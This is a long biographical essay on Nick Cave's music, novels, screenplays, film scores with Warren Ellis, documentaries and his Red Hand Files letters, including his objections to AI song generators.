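# Nick Cave: A Professional Biography, from The Birthday Party to the Red Hand Files

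## The bands: The Birthday Party, the Bad Seeds and Grinderman

Nick Cave (born 1957) is an Australian singer, songwriter, novelist, screenwriter and film composer who has led the rock band Nick Cave and the Bad Seeds since 1983. Since 2018 he has also answered readers' questions in the Red Hand Files, his website and email newsletter. People arguing about AI and art quote his letters because in them he argues against machine-made songs as a working songwriter. In Michigan Public's *Nick Cave wrestles with a 'Wild God'* (2024), he said he could see no good in song generators, AI services that turn a short written request into a finished recording, because they are based on the idea that art doesn't need struggle.

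In the same interview, Cave said that he writes his lyrics alone and that this is a dark time for him. He depends on collaborators for the music, and the way he makes songs has changed whenever they have changed.

### From Melbourne to Berlin

In 1973 Cave started a band with other pupils of Caulfield Grammar School, a private boys' school in Melbourne. Mick Harvey played guitar, Phill Calvert played drums, and they covered David Bowie, Lou Reed and Alice Cooper. Their friend Tracy Pew took up the bass after they left school. They discovered punk through two Australian groups, the Saints and Radio Birdman, and by late 1977 they were calling themselves the Boys Next Door and playing mostly fast songs of their own. The guitarist Rowland S. Howard, who joined in 1978, used feedback and, like Cave, had ambitions as a songwriter. "Shivers", which Howard had written for an earlier band, became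 the Boys Next Door's best-known song.

They moved to London in 1980 and renamed themselves The Birthday Party. Back home they had read about the new British bands in copies of the *NME* that arrived six weeks late by boat. In *Nick Cave's Bad Seeds and Collaborators interviewed*, Wray (2020) writes that they instead found mediocre groups, a hostile reception and squats where Howard became malnourished. Cave and Howard had also brought heroin habits with them. The band put its resentment into its concerts, which became frightening enough to draw crowds.

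Cave and Howard were the main writers at first. Pew wrote little of the music, but many of the songs are built on his heavy, repeating bass lines, and Harvey told the journalist Tom Pinnock that Pew was "kind of the centrepiece" of the group. Harvey's share of the writing grew quickly. He told the music site Louder that he co-wrote one song on *Prayers on Fire* (1981), three on *Junkyard* (1982) and more or less all the music on the EP *The Bad Seed* (1983). He wanted the sleazy jazz sound of film noir, and "Release the Bats", a 1981 single about vampires and sex, is in that style. The band meant the song as a parody of gothic rock, but gothic bands took it as a model.

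The Birthday Party recorded *Junkyard* live in the studio, mostly in Melbourne. Then Pew went to jail for drunk driving and petty theft, and Barry Adamson, bassist of the English band Magazine, filled in for him in London. The group dropped Calvert the same year, and Harvey moved to the drums. They then left for West Berlin.

Harvey traces the start of The Birthday Party's breakup to a van ride on tour, probably in Germany. Cave had the words to "Deep in the Woods" and asked Harvey to write the music with him. When Harvey asked why he didn't write it with Howard, who was also in the van, Cave said he didn't want to write with Howard any more. Harvey worked out the guitar line in about ten minutes while Cave sang over the engine noise. Howard plays it note for note on the record, and to listeners it sounds like a typical Howard part. Harvey made the decision to end the band, which gave its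 last concert in Melbourne in June 1983.

### The Bad Seeds with Harvey and Bargeld

Mute Records had agreed to release a solo album by Cave, and he gathered Harvey, Adamson and Blixa Bargeld, singer and guitarist of the Berlin group Einstürzende Neubauten. Bargeld had played on the last Birthday Party recordings, to Howard's distress. By 1984 the solo project had become Nick Cave and the Bad Seeds. Hugo Race, a guitarist in that first line-up, told Wray about a common view at the time that nothing was valid if it sounded like earlier music. On the tour for *From Her to Eternity* (1984), the band opened with "A Box for Black Paul", a slow, nine-minute piano song, and crowds who had come for The Birthday Party yelled and threw things.

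Cave would arrive with a lot of words and not much music, and "Tupelo", from *The Firstborn Is Dead* (1985), shows how the band built a song from that. The lyric describes Elvis Presley's birth in Tupelo, Mississippi, as a biblical event during a great storm, and borrows from a John Lee Hooker song about a flood in the same town. The album's title refers to Presley's stillborn twin. Harvey told Louder that Cave had the lyric, a rhythm in his delivery and a single chord, thumped over and over. Harvey suggested a circling bass line like the one Adamson had played on "Saint Huck", from the previous album. He tried playing that line backwards, changed it until it worked, and added a new chord for the chorus. Then Harvey on bass, Adamson on a tom-tom and Cave at the microphone played the song live for seven minutes without a metronome. Adamson has since suggested that Harvey stole his idea, and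 Harvey replies that this is why Adamson has a writing credit.

In 2024 Cave called his relationships with Harvey and Bargeld "deeply creative" but "primarily interpretive", meaning that he wrote and they interpreted. That seems to understate what both men did. Harvey composed the riff that "Tupelo" is built on. Bargeld, who by Harvey's account made noises more than he played guitar, wrote the music for "Stranger Than Kindness", on *Your Funeral... My Trial* (1986). Anita Lane, Cave's former girlfriend and an occasional lyricist for the band, wrote the words. Cave told Uncut magazine that the song is one of his favourites by the Bad Seeds, largely because he had nothing to do with writing it.

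### Stories, then a piano

Harvey regards *Your Funeral... My Trial* as the template for the next decade, when Cave's songs were typically stories with characters, crimes and a good deal of scripture. Cave went through drug rehabilitation after *Tender Prey* (1988), moved to São Paulo and made the gentler, piano-led *The Good Son* (1990). He explained in Uncut's *Nick Cave & The Bad Seeds* that the idea for *Henry's Dream* (1992) came from Brazilian street singers hammering at battered acoustic guitars. By then the band had a steadier core of Harvey, Bargeld, the Swiss drummer Thomas Wydler, the bassist Martyn Casey and the pianist Conway Savage. The American percussionist Jim Sclavunos joined soon after.

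The band also improvised in this period, though less than it does now. While making demos in Melbourne, Cave got tired of the chords he played out of habit and asked Harvey to play something in a key he didn't know. Harvey started a bass line in B minor, Wydler joined in, and Cave, at an organ, made up an entire song on the spot. He lost interest in it, and Harvey, Wydler and Bargeld had to persuade him to reuse the music on *Let Love In* (1994). With different words, it became "Red Right Hand", later the theme of the television series *Peaky Blinders*.

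*Murder Ballads* (1996) took the storytelling about as far as it would go. When the album was nearly finished, Sclavunos brought in a book of prison poetry containing an obscene version of the old ballad "Stagger Lee". The band recorded it in two takes, within minutes of Cave reading it. The album also included "Where the Wild Roses Grow", a duet with the pop star Kylie Minogue in which a killer and his victim take turns singing. It gave Cave his first mainstream hit in Britain and Australia and won three ARIA awards, the Australian music industry's prizes.

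Cave began his next record, *The Boatman's Call* (1997), when he got bored with the mixing of *Murder Ballads*, went into an adjacent studio and taped some new songs at the piano as rough examples. He told Uncut that the sound was "kind of an accident", but he kept it, and the album has hardly any band on it. He also dropped the characters and wrote love songs. Some are religious, and several come directly from relationships that had just ended. Harvey thought the record could almost have been a solo album.

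That left a band of strong personalities with less to do. *Nocturama* (2003) gave the players more room but received mixed reviews, and Bargeld left that year to spend more time on Einstürzende Neubauten.

### Grinderman

Cave had toured for several years under his own name with three of the Bad Seeds: Casey, Sclavunos and the violinist Warren Ellis. The same four had worked up material for the double album *Abattoir Blues / The Lyre of Orpheus* (2004), which Cave later likened to a giant clogged artery. In 2006 they became a separate band, Grinderman. Cave wanted to escape both the size of the Bad Seeds and two decades of expectations about what a Nick Cave song was.

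The main change in method was that Cave began composing on electric guitar, which he had rarely played, so he couldn't rely on his habits at the piano. The four then traded musical fragments in the studio. Sclavunos described it to Wray as a crucible in which they could "pound a lot of random things together", safely away from the Bad Seeds' legacy. The results were short, crude, funny garage rock, and the debut album came out in 2007. When the band opened for the White Stripes at Madison Square Garden that summer, Cave thought for a while that the audience was about to boo, which he later said felt great.

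Some of this went into the next Bad Seeds album, *Dig, Lazarus, Dig!!!* (2008). According to Drowned in Sound's *Carnivals of the Grotesque*, the four members of Grinderman held the first informal sessions for it. In the same piece, Cave complained that everything he wrote at a piano sounded like a ballad, so he wrote some of the songs on his children's toy keyboard, with its built-in drumbeat. He had noticed that a groove made heavy lyrics easier to take.

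Harvey, who had worked with Cave since school, was not in Grinderman. He left the Bad Seeds in January 2009, giving personal and professional reasons. Ed Kuepper, who replaced him on tour, told Wray more bluntly that he took Grinderman as the sign of a split, since otherwise "why do it?" Harvey's departure left Cave as the only original member of the Bad Seeds. Grinderman made a second album in 2010 and broke up in December 2011, reuniting only for two shows in 2013.

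### Writing with Warren Ellis

Ellis, who also plays in the instrumental trio Dirty Three, first appeared with the Bad Seeds as a guest on *Let Love In*. After Harvey left, Ellis became Cave's writing partner, which Cave says he had not had before. Ellis starts a loop, a short figure on violin or synthesizer that repeats without developing, and Cave plays and sings over it without a plan, with pages of lyrics to hand. They record long stretches of this, most of it useless, and afterwards look for passages worth keeping. A song therefore takes shape late. Cave says he often refuses to sing on a piece of music until Ellis badgers him into it, and that Ellis has more faith in Cave's abilities than Cave does. The two were composing film scores in the same way, and Ellis told Wray that each kind of work fed the other.

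The first full result was *Push the Sky Away* (2013), produced by Nick Launay, who had first worked with Cave on a Birthday Party single in 1981, according to *Nick Cave & The Magical Fabrique*. It is a quiet record with few choruses, but after it and *Skeleton Tree* (2016) the Bad Seeds went from theatres to arenas. Sclavunos thought people underestimate the public's appetite for music that isn't obvious.

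Cave and Ellis wrote and recorded *Skeleton Tree* just before Cave's fifteen-year-old son Arthur died in an accident in July 2015. Cave went back to finish it some months later, a decision he now calls stupid. The other Bad Seeds could not work out what to add to the music, which felt too raw for drums or much else, and they play little on it. For *Ghosteen* (2019), an album built around Arthur's absence, Cave and Ellis went to a studio in Malibu and brought the band in afterwards, with the same result.

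### "The Mercy Seat" and "Spinning Song"

"The Mercy Seat", from *Tender Prey*, shows how far the method had moved. The song is the monologue of a man about to die in the electric chair, and its title is also the name for the cover of the Ark of the Covenant, God's throne in the Old Testament. The chorus repeats fifteen times, with small changes that advance the story. The prisoner keeps insisting that he has told the truth and does not fear death, until at the end he admits to a lie, though Cave leaves open which claim was false.

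Cave wrote "The Mercy Seat" over several months when he was meant to be working on his first novel, jotting lines in a notebook he kept beside it. He told Bonner, Dalton and colleagues, in *Nick Cave & The Bad Seeds*, that the song came from "a less conscious place" than others of the time. The music had several starting points, which was unusual for the band. Cave wanted the racing drum-machine sound of the New York duo Suicide. Harvey made a bass figure by hitting the strings with drumsticks, and reused some chords from a song he had written for Lane. Cave worked out a cycle of seven chords around the figure. They built the track on a tape loop and added to it until they had filled 48 tracks, in sessions spread over six months and studios in Berlin, London and Melbourne. Everybody was in a bad way. Harvey recalled in Uncut (2009) that the producer, Tony Cohen, vanished for a day and was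 found to have been asleep in a ventilation shaft. The band thought the song was monumental but could not make it sound that way, and remixed it many times. Years later Cave could not remember why Harvey had a writing credit. Johnny Cash recorded the song in 2000, which Cave took as an endorsement from one of his heroes.

"Spinning Song", which opens *Ghosteen*, also tells a story for about half its length, a fairy tale about a king of rock and roll, plainly Elvis again, and his queen, who plants a tree. The tree holds a nest, and in the nest is a bird with a feather. The king dies, the tree goes back to the earth, and the feather spins upward. The tale then gives way to someone sitting in a kitchen with the radio on. Cave tells that person he loves them and promises, in a high, exposed voice, that peace will come. The song never returns to its opening, unlike "The Mercy Seat", which grows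 tenser as it repeats its chorus.

By Cave's account of the album, he and Ellis worked in a room together and the band then had almost nothing to add, so the record has no drums, no guitar and very little bass. "Spinning Song" fits that description, with the voice well forward over a slow electronic pulse. The 1988 song also has repetition underneath it, so a loop alone doesn't distinguish the two methods. In 1988 the band spent half a year adding to the loop, while in 2019 Cave and Ellis left it more or less bare. Cave still wrote the words alone under the new method.

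### From *Carnage* to the present

During the Covid lockdowns Cave and Ellis made an album, *Carnage* (2021), under their own names. It was the third record in a row on which the Bad Seeds had played little or not at all, and Cave decided to bring them back for the next one, for the health of the band. He began writing *Wild God* (2024) on New Year's Day 2023, according to the album page on his website, Nick Cave's *Wild God*. He and Ellis produced it, the band added its parts in Provence and London, and Colin Greenwood of Radiohead played some of the bass. Wydler returned to the drums after three years of illness. For the end of "Conversion", Ellis sent Cave into a room with about twenty gospel singers to disrupt them. Cave shouted whatever came into his head, and they answered in time. This was a rare exception to his rule of writing lyrics beforehand and alone. Cave advised other bandleaders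 to leave the band off a few records and let it come back renewed.

The Bad Seeds toured North America with *Wild God* in the spring of 2025 and released a concert album, *Live God*, at the end of the year. They began a European tour on 10 June 2026. Stereogum's *Nick Cave & Bad Seeds Kick Off Euro Tour With Live Rarities* (2026) reported that the first set included seldom-played songs and a Pogues cover. Three weeks later they were in Berlin, where Cave screamed at the audience and the audience screamed back, according to the German site laut.de's profile *Nick Cave*. Klein (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Nick Cave Plots Intimate 2027 Solo Tour With Colin Greenwood*, that Cave will tour in 2027 with only his piano and Greenwood's bass, including two nights at the Royal Albert Hall in London.

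## Novels, screenplays and film scores

Cave wrote "The Mercy Seat" when he was supposed to be writing his first novel, *And the Ass Saw the Angel* (1989). The novel was the first long work he made without a band. He has since published a second novel, written screenplays, and composed more than a dozen film scores with Warren Ellis.

### *And the Ass Saw the Angel*

The book began as a film script called *Swampland*. Cave told Shelley, in *RELEASE THE ASS*, that he spent a few intense months on it in Los Angeles before it proved impractical. He then signed a contract for a book, though he couldn't remember whether he had sensed that he needed the pressure or had just had too many drinks. He wrote the novel in a room in West Berlin, and the editing took two years.

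Euchrid Eucrow, the main character of *And the Ass Saw the Angel*, is mute and, like the Elvis of "Tupelo", was born alongside a dead brother. His mother is a violent drunk. His father builds steel traps, drops the maimed animals into a disused water tank and watches them kill each other. The family lives in a sugar-cane valley in the 1940s, part American South and part Australian outback, among a strict religious sect that shuns them. It rains for years and the cane economy collapses. The father murders the mother, and Euchrid retreats to a swamp, believing that an angel visits him there and that God has made him a spy. The sect reveres a foundling called Beth as a child-saint, and Beth thinks Euchrid is divine. He slips into her room, her avengers hunt him down, and she dies giving birth.

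Euchrid is mute, so Cave could write his narration in language that, unlike a lyric, didn't have to work aloud. He mixed biblical language, Southern dialect and gutter slang, and used spelling to show an accent, as in "Ah cannot, in all honesty, state the exact age ah was". He broke up the story with lists, genealogies and fragments of scripture.

He also had room to change the reader's mind about Euchrid slowly. A third-person narrator gives a reliable account for much of the book, but the last part is Euchrid's monologue. Cave told Shelley that the biggest challenge was keeping the reader's sympathy for someone who turns out to be "just a criminally insane bastard". The prisoner in "The Mercy Seat" also loses his credibility at the end, but by then the listener has known him for only a few minutes.

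Reviewers disagreed mainly about the prose. Publishers Weekly's *And the Ass Saw the Angel* (1990) called the novel innovative, "if wildly idiosyncratic", and thought it might win over adventurous readers. The List (1992) found it absorbing and said it would disappoint anyone hoping to attack the rock star turned author. Kirkus Reviews (1990) admired the mythology but judged Cave "very promising but also very self-indulgent" and found many passages wilfully obscure. Graham Reid, in the New Zealand music site Elsewhere's *NICK CAVE INTERVIEWED (1992)*, called the novel "almost impenetrable". Cave partly agreed. He told Shelley that he found books like his hard to read, that he had become sickened by how much of the draft was superfluous, and that whole chapters had been cut.

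He also said that prose came to him much more easily than lyrics, which he called a nightmare. The songs he had in mind for the next album, *The Good Son*, were short and simple, and he thought this was a reaction against the book.

### *The Death of Bunny Munro*

Cave's second novel, *The Death of Bunny Munro* (2009), also started as a screenplay, this time for the Australian director John Hillcoat. It is set in 2003 around Brighton, the English seaside town where Cave lived. Bunny sells beauty products door to door and tries to have sex with most of the women he meets. After his wife, Libby, kills herself, he takes their young son on his sales rounds, drinks more and more, and starts seeing her ghost. A serial killer is also heading towards the town.

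Cave wrote *The Death of Bunny Munro* in the third person, in fairly plain comic prose with no invented dialect. A reviewer in *The Times* said it read like a good indie movie. As in his first novel, Cave kept the reader close to an appalling man for hundreds of pages, this time with a child watching. Kirkus Reviews (2009) thought Bunny reached a "broken grace" despite his repellent character, and called the book "profane and profound by turns" and not for everyone. Mark Gomes, in *Australian Book Review*, was more sceptical. He saw a familiar biblical pattern of sin and atonement, with the salesman as a thinly disguised Christ. Despite the novel's "remarkable lyricism", he doubted that it added much to the subject of lust wrecking a family. The *Literary Review* also nominated it for its Bad Sex in Fiction Award.

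At least four production companies tried and failed to film the book. Cave explained, "No one would play the character!" Matt Smith eventually did, in a six-part series that Sky Atlantic broadcast in November and December 2025. Pete Jackson wrote the scripts and Isabella Eklöf directed, with Cave as an executive producer. Reviews were mostly good, and the *Guardian* gave it five stars. Cave and Ellis recorded the score in Shoreditch, east London, according to The Upcoming's *Nick Cave and Warren Ellis to score Sky's The Death of Bunny* (2025). They had also written music for the 2009 audiobook.

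Between the novel and the series, Cave published *The Sick Bag Song* (2015), a mixture of verse and tour diary that he began on airline sick bags while crossing North America with the Bad Seeds.

### Three films with John Hillcoat

Cave's first film with Hillcoat was *Ghosts... of the Civil Dead* (1988), a drama about a high-security prison. The List credits him with the original script, while Elsewhere says he only assisted. He was one of several writers, so The List may be referring to an early draft. He also worked on the music and played an uncontrollable convict whom the authorities bring into the prison to provoke violence and justify a crackdown. The List did not consider his acting a match for Anthony Hopkins's.

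Cave wrote the script for *The Proposition* (2005), a Western set in the Australian outback in the late nineteenth century. A police captain holds two outlaw brothers and tells the elder he can save the younger from hanging if he finds and kills a third brother. Cave said in 2013 that screenwriting was pure storytelling, and reminded him of the stories he used to tell his sister every night to get her to sleep. When he wrote the script, he had largely stopped building whole albums out of characters and crimes, as he had on *Murder Ballads*, and a screenplay gave him somewhere to put them. It also let him leave out the narrator, so that the captain and the outlaws could each be right about something, which is hard to do in a song with one singer.

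Cave adapted the screenplay for *Lawless* (2012) from Matt Bondurant's novel about a family of bootleggers in Depression-era Virginia. He also wrote a script for a sequel to *Gladiator* at Russell Crowe's request, but the studio rejected it.

### How Cave and Ellis write a score

Usually, the director goes through the film and decides where to put music and what it should achieve, which composers call "spotting". The composer then writes a piece for each spot, makes demos, and hires musicians to replace the electronic sounds in the demos with real instruments.

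Cave and Warren Ellis had never scored a feature together before *The Proposition*, and Ellis said in BFI's *Warren Ellis on his best soundtracks* that he had no idea how to do it. They worked out some musical ideas by themselves, watched the film once, and then improvised for ten or eleven hours a day. Ellis told Albrechtsen (2015), in *Accidents?*, that they finished in four or five days with ten CDs of ideas, some great and some "crap". While they played, an editor tried the recordings against scenes and called them over when something worked.

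Cave and Ellis have kept to this method. In *Warren Ellis*, Ellis told Turner that about 80 per cent of the music is improvised. He said they make complete pieces with a beginning, middle and end, never fifteen seconds of mood for a particular moment. Because they don't write the music to fit the action, it tends to arrive slightly before or after what is on screen. Ellis compared this to Billie Holiday singing behind the beat, which makes the band seem to push forward. In DIY's *Nick Cave and Warren Ellis to release 'Loin Des Hommes' soundtrack*, Cave similarly attributed the tension between music and picture to chance.

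Ellis usually starts with a sound. On *The Proposition* he recorded the same performance through several amplifiers, then raised and lowered the volume of each to change the atmosphere without changing the notes. For the French film *Loin des hommes*, set during the Algerian war, he made bass notes by blowing across champagne magnums and used a pedal to lower a flute by two octaves. Cave then found the melodies, and the two added chords.

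### *The Assassination of Jesse James by the Coward Robert Ford*

The method nearly failed on their second feature, *The Assassination of Jesse James by the Coward Robert Ford* (2007), which Andrew Dominik, an old acquaintance of Cave's, wrote and directed. Brad Pitt plays the outlaw and Casey Affleck plays the admirer who shoots him. Dominik at first wanted Cave only to play a barroom singer in one scene. According to *Warren Ellis and Andrew Dominik on This Much I Know to be* (Wetherall, 2022), Cave asked whether he could do the music too, and Dominik didn't know how to say no. Cave also got the singing part. Dominik has since made two documentaries about Cave and a video for him with AI.

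Cave and Ellis recorded a batch of music and sent it to Dominik, who liked a tune or so and told Cave on the phone that the rest was not good enough. Dominik recalled in The Playlist's *Andrew Dominik Talks Reuniting With Nick Cave & Warren Ellis* (2022) that Cave was really upset, because this had never happened to him before. Ellis burst into tears at Air Studios in London, thinking he could no longer do it. Then they slowed down some chord sequences and came up with "Song for Bob", which Dominik accepted at once. Dominik said the whole score reached him two weeks after the call.

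The scoring mixer, Jake Jackson, described the sessions to Designing Sound (2007). Cave and Ellis arrived with ideas and played most of the instruments themselves. Jackson recorded them and made a quick mix of every take, which the music editor, Gerard McCann, fitted to the picture. They then added or replaced parts while watching the scene. Occasionally they ran the entire film and changed whatever felt wrong. They made several versions of some pieces because the edit kept changing. Filmmaker Magazine reported that shooting had ended in 2005 and that Warner Bros. then had Dominik test and recut the film repeatedly. Dominik stayed away from the sessions and commented on what they sent him.

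Late in the process, the arranger Matt Dunkley wrote parts for a small string section. Dominik discarded most of these and used the rough mixes, so the strings in the film are largely Ellis's overdubbed violin. The album has the full arrangements. Dominik still tells Cave and Ellis that his mixes were better, and Ellis now thinks Dominik was probably right. Hot Press' *Music From The Motion Picture The Assassination of Jesse James* (2007) called the album much closer to a conventional film score than *The Proposition*.

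Cave could overrule criticism of his work in a band but not when scoring the film, and the score is better for it. Ellis told Turner that his great discovery was how liberating it was to be told to redo something.

### Later scores

Cave and Ellis scored Hillcoat's *The Road* (2009), from Cormac McCarthy's novel about a father and son crossing a ruined country. Ellis said that they kept holding the music back because the story was so loaded that a "weedy violin" on top would have been ridiculous. A simple piano theme follows the father and son. Cave and Ellis later returned to Westerns, this time with modern settings, in *Hell or High Water* (2016), about two brothers who rob banks in Texas, and *Wind River* (2017), about a murder on a reservation in Wyoming.

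Cave and Ellis worked with Dominik again on *Blonde* (2022), the Marilyn Monroe film he had been trying to make since 2008. They later scored *Back to Black* (2024), about the singer Amy Winehouse, and wrote "Song for Amy" for it, which Cave sings. Their newest score is for *Jo Nesbø's Detective Hole*, a nine-part Norwegian crime series released on 26 March 2026. In Netflix's *Nick Cave & Warren Ellis to Compose Original Score*, Nesbø said he had always written to their music.

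### From the scores to the albums

Ellis told Goggins, in *Warren Ellis*, that *The Proposition* was the turning point in his work with Cave because it showed them they could make music that wasn't based on songs. The first result was Grinderman. Ellis told Albrechtsen that the Bad Seeds had a lot of rules, and that he and Cave wanted the freedom of the film sessions in a band. The dates fit his account, since they scored *The Proposition* before Grinderman existed.

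The effect on the Bad Seeds took longer to show. Film music can do without a chorus or a drummer and stay on one figure for as long as the scene lasts. Much of *Skeleton Tree* and *Ghosteen* is like that, with Cave's voice in place of the picture. Ellis told Wetherall that he approaches scores and albums the same way, and that in a score the image takes the role of the lyrics.

"Shattered Ground", from *Carnage*, is perhaps the clearest case. According to Dominik, the vocal on the record is from the first time Cave sang it. While Ellis played a synthesizer part, Cave put together words from two songs without knowing where the music would go next. They then cut it off and kept it. Dominik says they made the album in two days, though he admits that watching them may have given him a false idea of how hard it is to make music. Scoring doesn't explain the whole change, because Harvey, who had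 done most to arrange Cave's songs, also left in 2009.

### The documentaries

*20,000 Days on Earth* (2014), directed by the artists Iain Forsyth and Jane Pollard, is partly a documentary and partly an imagined version of Cave's 20,000th day, when he was 54. He wakes up, talks to a psychoanalyst, visits an archive of his own past and drives around Brighton while former collaborators, including Bargeld and Kylie Minogue, appear in his car and talk to him. The film-makers set up these encounters, but the conversations are unscripted, and the scenes of the band recording *Push the Sky Away* are real.

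Cave is not in control in *One More Time with Feeling* (2016). After his son Arthur's death, he did not want to give interviews about *Skeleton Tree*, so Dominik filmed him and the band around the making of the album and agreed that Cave would have the final say. In Wray's *Inside Nick Cave and Warren Ellis's creative partnership*, Dominik said the film caught Cave in "the midst of a shattering". Cave performs the songs and tries to say what has happened to him. Dominik told Wetherall that Cave says the right things, but tentatively. Ellis remembers the making of the film as a fog.

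Dominik's second documentary, *This Much I Know to Be True* (2022), shows Cave and Ellis performing songs from *Ghosteen* and *Carnage*, and includes a visit from Marianne Faithfull, still weak from Covid. Dominik thought Cave had by then absorbed the loss, though not necessarily recovered from it. Dominik told The Playlist that he would like to keep making these films every few years until they are all dead, and that next time he wants to be in the room while they make the record.

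## How Cave explains his work: Faith, Hope and Carnage and the Red Hand Files

Cave has explained his songs in public since the late 1990s, when he gave a lecture on why love songs are sad, but in *One More Time with Feeling* he struggled to say what had happened to him. Since 2018 he has explained himself mostly by answering questions from strangers.

### "The Secret Life of the Love Song"

Cave gave the lecture in Vienna and later gave a slightly revised version at the Royal Festival Hall in London. AnOther magazine, which printed the text in 2004 and has it online as *A Lecture on Love Songs by Nick Cave*, dates the Vienna lecture to September 1999. But The Pastor's Workshop, a site for preachers, dates the London version to March 1999, a year after the first, so the Vienna lecture was probably in 1998. Cave later placed the lecture at the front of *The Complete Lyrics 1978–2022*.

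Cave's father, an English teacher at his school, died unexpectedly when Cave was nineteen. Cave told the Vienna audience that he learned to fill the hole by writing, and that through language he "wrote God into existence". He based his definition of a love song on this experience. In his view, the singer may be praising someone, raging at them or begging them to come back, but underneath he is always addressing God and trying to fill the silence between himself and God with words. The song is sad because the singer longs for something he doesn't have. Cave called this sadness *saudade*, Portuguese for an inexplicable yearning, and *duende*, the poet Federico García Lorca's name for the dark power in certain works of art.

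Cave thinks a love song can't just be happy. His main reason is that anyone who loves risks pain, so listeners won't believe a writer about the joy if he leaves the pain out. In Lou Reed's "Perfect Day", two lovers drink sangria in the park and go to the zoo. Cave thinks the song would be sentimental without the third verse, where the singer admits he had briefly thought he was someone good. He learned from Psalm 137 that love and hatred could exist in the same song. The psalm begins with exiles weeping for Jerusalem and ends with a blessing on whoever smashes their enemies' children against the stones. Cave also heard a terrifying account of abuse in Kylie Minogue's dance hit "Better the Devil You Know".

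His last example was his own "Far from Me", from *The Boatman's Call*. It took him four months to write, as long as the relationship it describes. He wrote the first verse in the first week. While things were going well, he wrote pages of possible fourth verses, including a pretty one about camellias and magnolias, but he couldn't finish the song until the relationship had collapsed. He said his songs often seem to know more about his life than he does.

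That is good evidence of how Cave works, but weaker evidence about love songs in general. He called love songs without an ache "Hate Songs disguised as Love Songs", a definition that rules out any cheerful song that might count against him. His narrower point about believing the writer is more convincing. He also worried that duende was too fragile to survive "the brutality of technology", about twenty years before he first wrote about AI.

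### From the stage to the newsletter

In the lecture, Cave describes loss as the thing that starts a person writing, but Arthur's death in 2015 stopped him from writing. In the first of the Red Hand Files, *Issue #1* (2018), he wrote that for a year he had found it difficult to work out how to write. He and his wife, Susie, had lost their sense of wonder, the ability to be awed by things, which he thinks is central to an artist's life. He credited work and community with bringing it back. At concerts he felt that many people in the audience were grieving too, and that suffering was "the connective tissue that held us all together". He concluded that people are "hardwired for transcendence", able to rise above what has happened to them.

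He also became more frank. In *Issue #97*, Cave (2020) explained that he had nothing left to conceal because the world had done its worst, and that he no longer had the stamina to keep up appearances.

In March 2018 Cave announced four evenings in Massachusetts and New York at which the audience could ask him anything. He said that audiences ask more challenging and revealing questions than interviewers do, and that he and his audiences had both been willing to open up at recent concerts (Malt, 2018, *Nick Cave announces US speaking tour*). He would have a piano there in case "it all goes horribly wrong". The evenings were called "So, What Do You Want to Know?" (Wink, 2018, *Nick Cave Is Doing A Run Of Q&As in the USA*). In New York he sat on a barstool, took questions for nearly three hours and played fifteen songs, according to Rolling Stone's *9 Things We Learned From Nick Cave's Open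 Forum Q&A*.

He continued the format on a longer tour, "Conversations with Nick Cave", and in September 2018 began doing much the same in writing. The tour returns to North America in April 2027. In his announcement, reprinted in the Here Comes the Flood blog post *Nick Cave*, he called the original shows a "strange, almost desperate idea" that became deeply healing for him.

### How the Red Hand Files work

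Anyone can send a question through the website. Cave has no moderator and says nobody else reads the questions. He saves the ones he feels able to answer in a file, and when it is time to write, he picks the one that stands out to him. He publishes it with the reader's first name and town, and replies with a letter that begins "Dear" and nearly always ends "Love, Nick". Sometimes he answers several people together, or fills an issue with dozens of very short replies.

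Cave received about 100 letters a week in the first year, according to KTVQ's *A rock star was asked what God's voice sounds like* (2019). By May 2020 he was reading about fifty a day. Cave wrote in *Issue #121* (2020) that during the pandemic more and more letters came from people who had lost jobs, homes or relatives. Seven Circumstances' *How to be kind to your fans* (2022) quotes his announcement of the 50,000th question in December 2021. In *Issue #359* (2026), he wrote that he was still receiving hundreds each week.

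Cave published *Issue #300* (2024) six years to the week after he began, averaging nearly one letter a week. He has since slowed to about one every ten days, reaching *Issue #381* (2026) on 9 November. For the 300th, he had reversed the usual format and asked readers where they find joy. More than 2,000 replied within days. One reader, from Limerick, wrote only "Golf", which for some reason made Cave cry.

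The Red Hand Files has no interviewer, so Cave hears from people a journalist would never quote. He also chooses the questions, takes as long as he likes to answer, and faces no follow-up. To his credit, he publishes some of the rude questions. The site's 2026 index includes a reader's complaint that most of the questions amount to "my family member died, I'm sad!" and that the answers are all much the same.

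### The letter to Cynthia

Cave's best-known letter on grief is Issue #6, from October 2018. A reader named Cynthia had lost her father, her sister and her first love, and felt that they communicated with her in dreams. She asked whether he and Susie felt that Arthur was with them. In his reply, which the Letters of Note newsletter reprinted as *Grief is non-negotiable*, Cave wrote, "if we love, we grieve. That's the deal." He said grief is so vast that a mourner's mind produces ghosts and visitations. He said that he heard Arthur talking to him and that Arthur comforted Susie in her sleep, but each time he added that Arthur "may not be there". He called the spirits ideas, the work of an imagination waking up after a calamity, and told Cynthia to summon them anyway, because they would lead her back to the world.

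Cave's advice to Cynthia to will her spirits alive is close to what he said in Vienna, that he had written God into existence. In both cases he cares less about whether something exists than about what believing in it does for a person. Someone who thinks the dead are either present or not may find that evasive, but Cynthia hadn't asked for proof, and it is hard to see what else he could honestly have told her.

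Cave said in a note on his website, *Letter to Cynthia*, that this was the first time he had been able to put his contradictory feelings into words. He and Ellis recorded the letter in 2020 and released it as a single. He has been similarly undecided about God, telling a reader in Argentina that the more absent God feels, the more necessary his own search for meaning becomes. Ten years after Arthur's death, he wrote that the pain remains but "evolves over time", according to Happy Mag's *It's been ten years since Arthur*.

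### Playing in Israel

In December 2018 Cave published a letter he had sent to the musician and producer Brian Eno about two Bad Seeds concerts in Tel Aviv the year before. Palestinian campaigners had urged him to cancel them as part of the movement for boycott, divestment and sanctions (BDS). In *Palestinians to Nick Cave*, the BDS Movement told him that since his last concert there, in 1998, the settler population of the occupied West Bank had grown to over half a million and Israel had barred more than 10,000 Palestinians born in Jerusalem from living in the city's occupied east. Artists for Palestine UK also sent him an open letter, signed by Roger Waters, formerly of Pink Floyd, and other musicians.

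Cave went to Israel and told a press conference in Tel Aviv that he had avoided the country for years because he feared public humiliation by "Roger Waters and co", and was now making a stand against people who bully and silence musicians. Malt (2017) collected the replies in *Artists For Palestine responds to Nick Cave as Bad Seeds go ahead*. Artists for Palestine observed that he had not mentioned the word "Palestinian". Eno found talk of silencing "rather grating" when a few million people were permanently silenced. Waters told Cave that his music was irrelevant because the issue was human rights.

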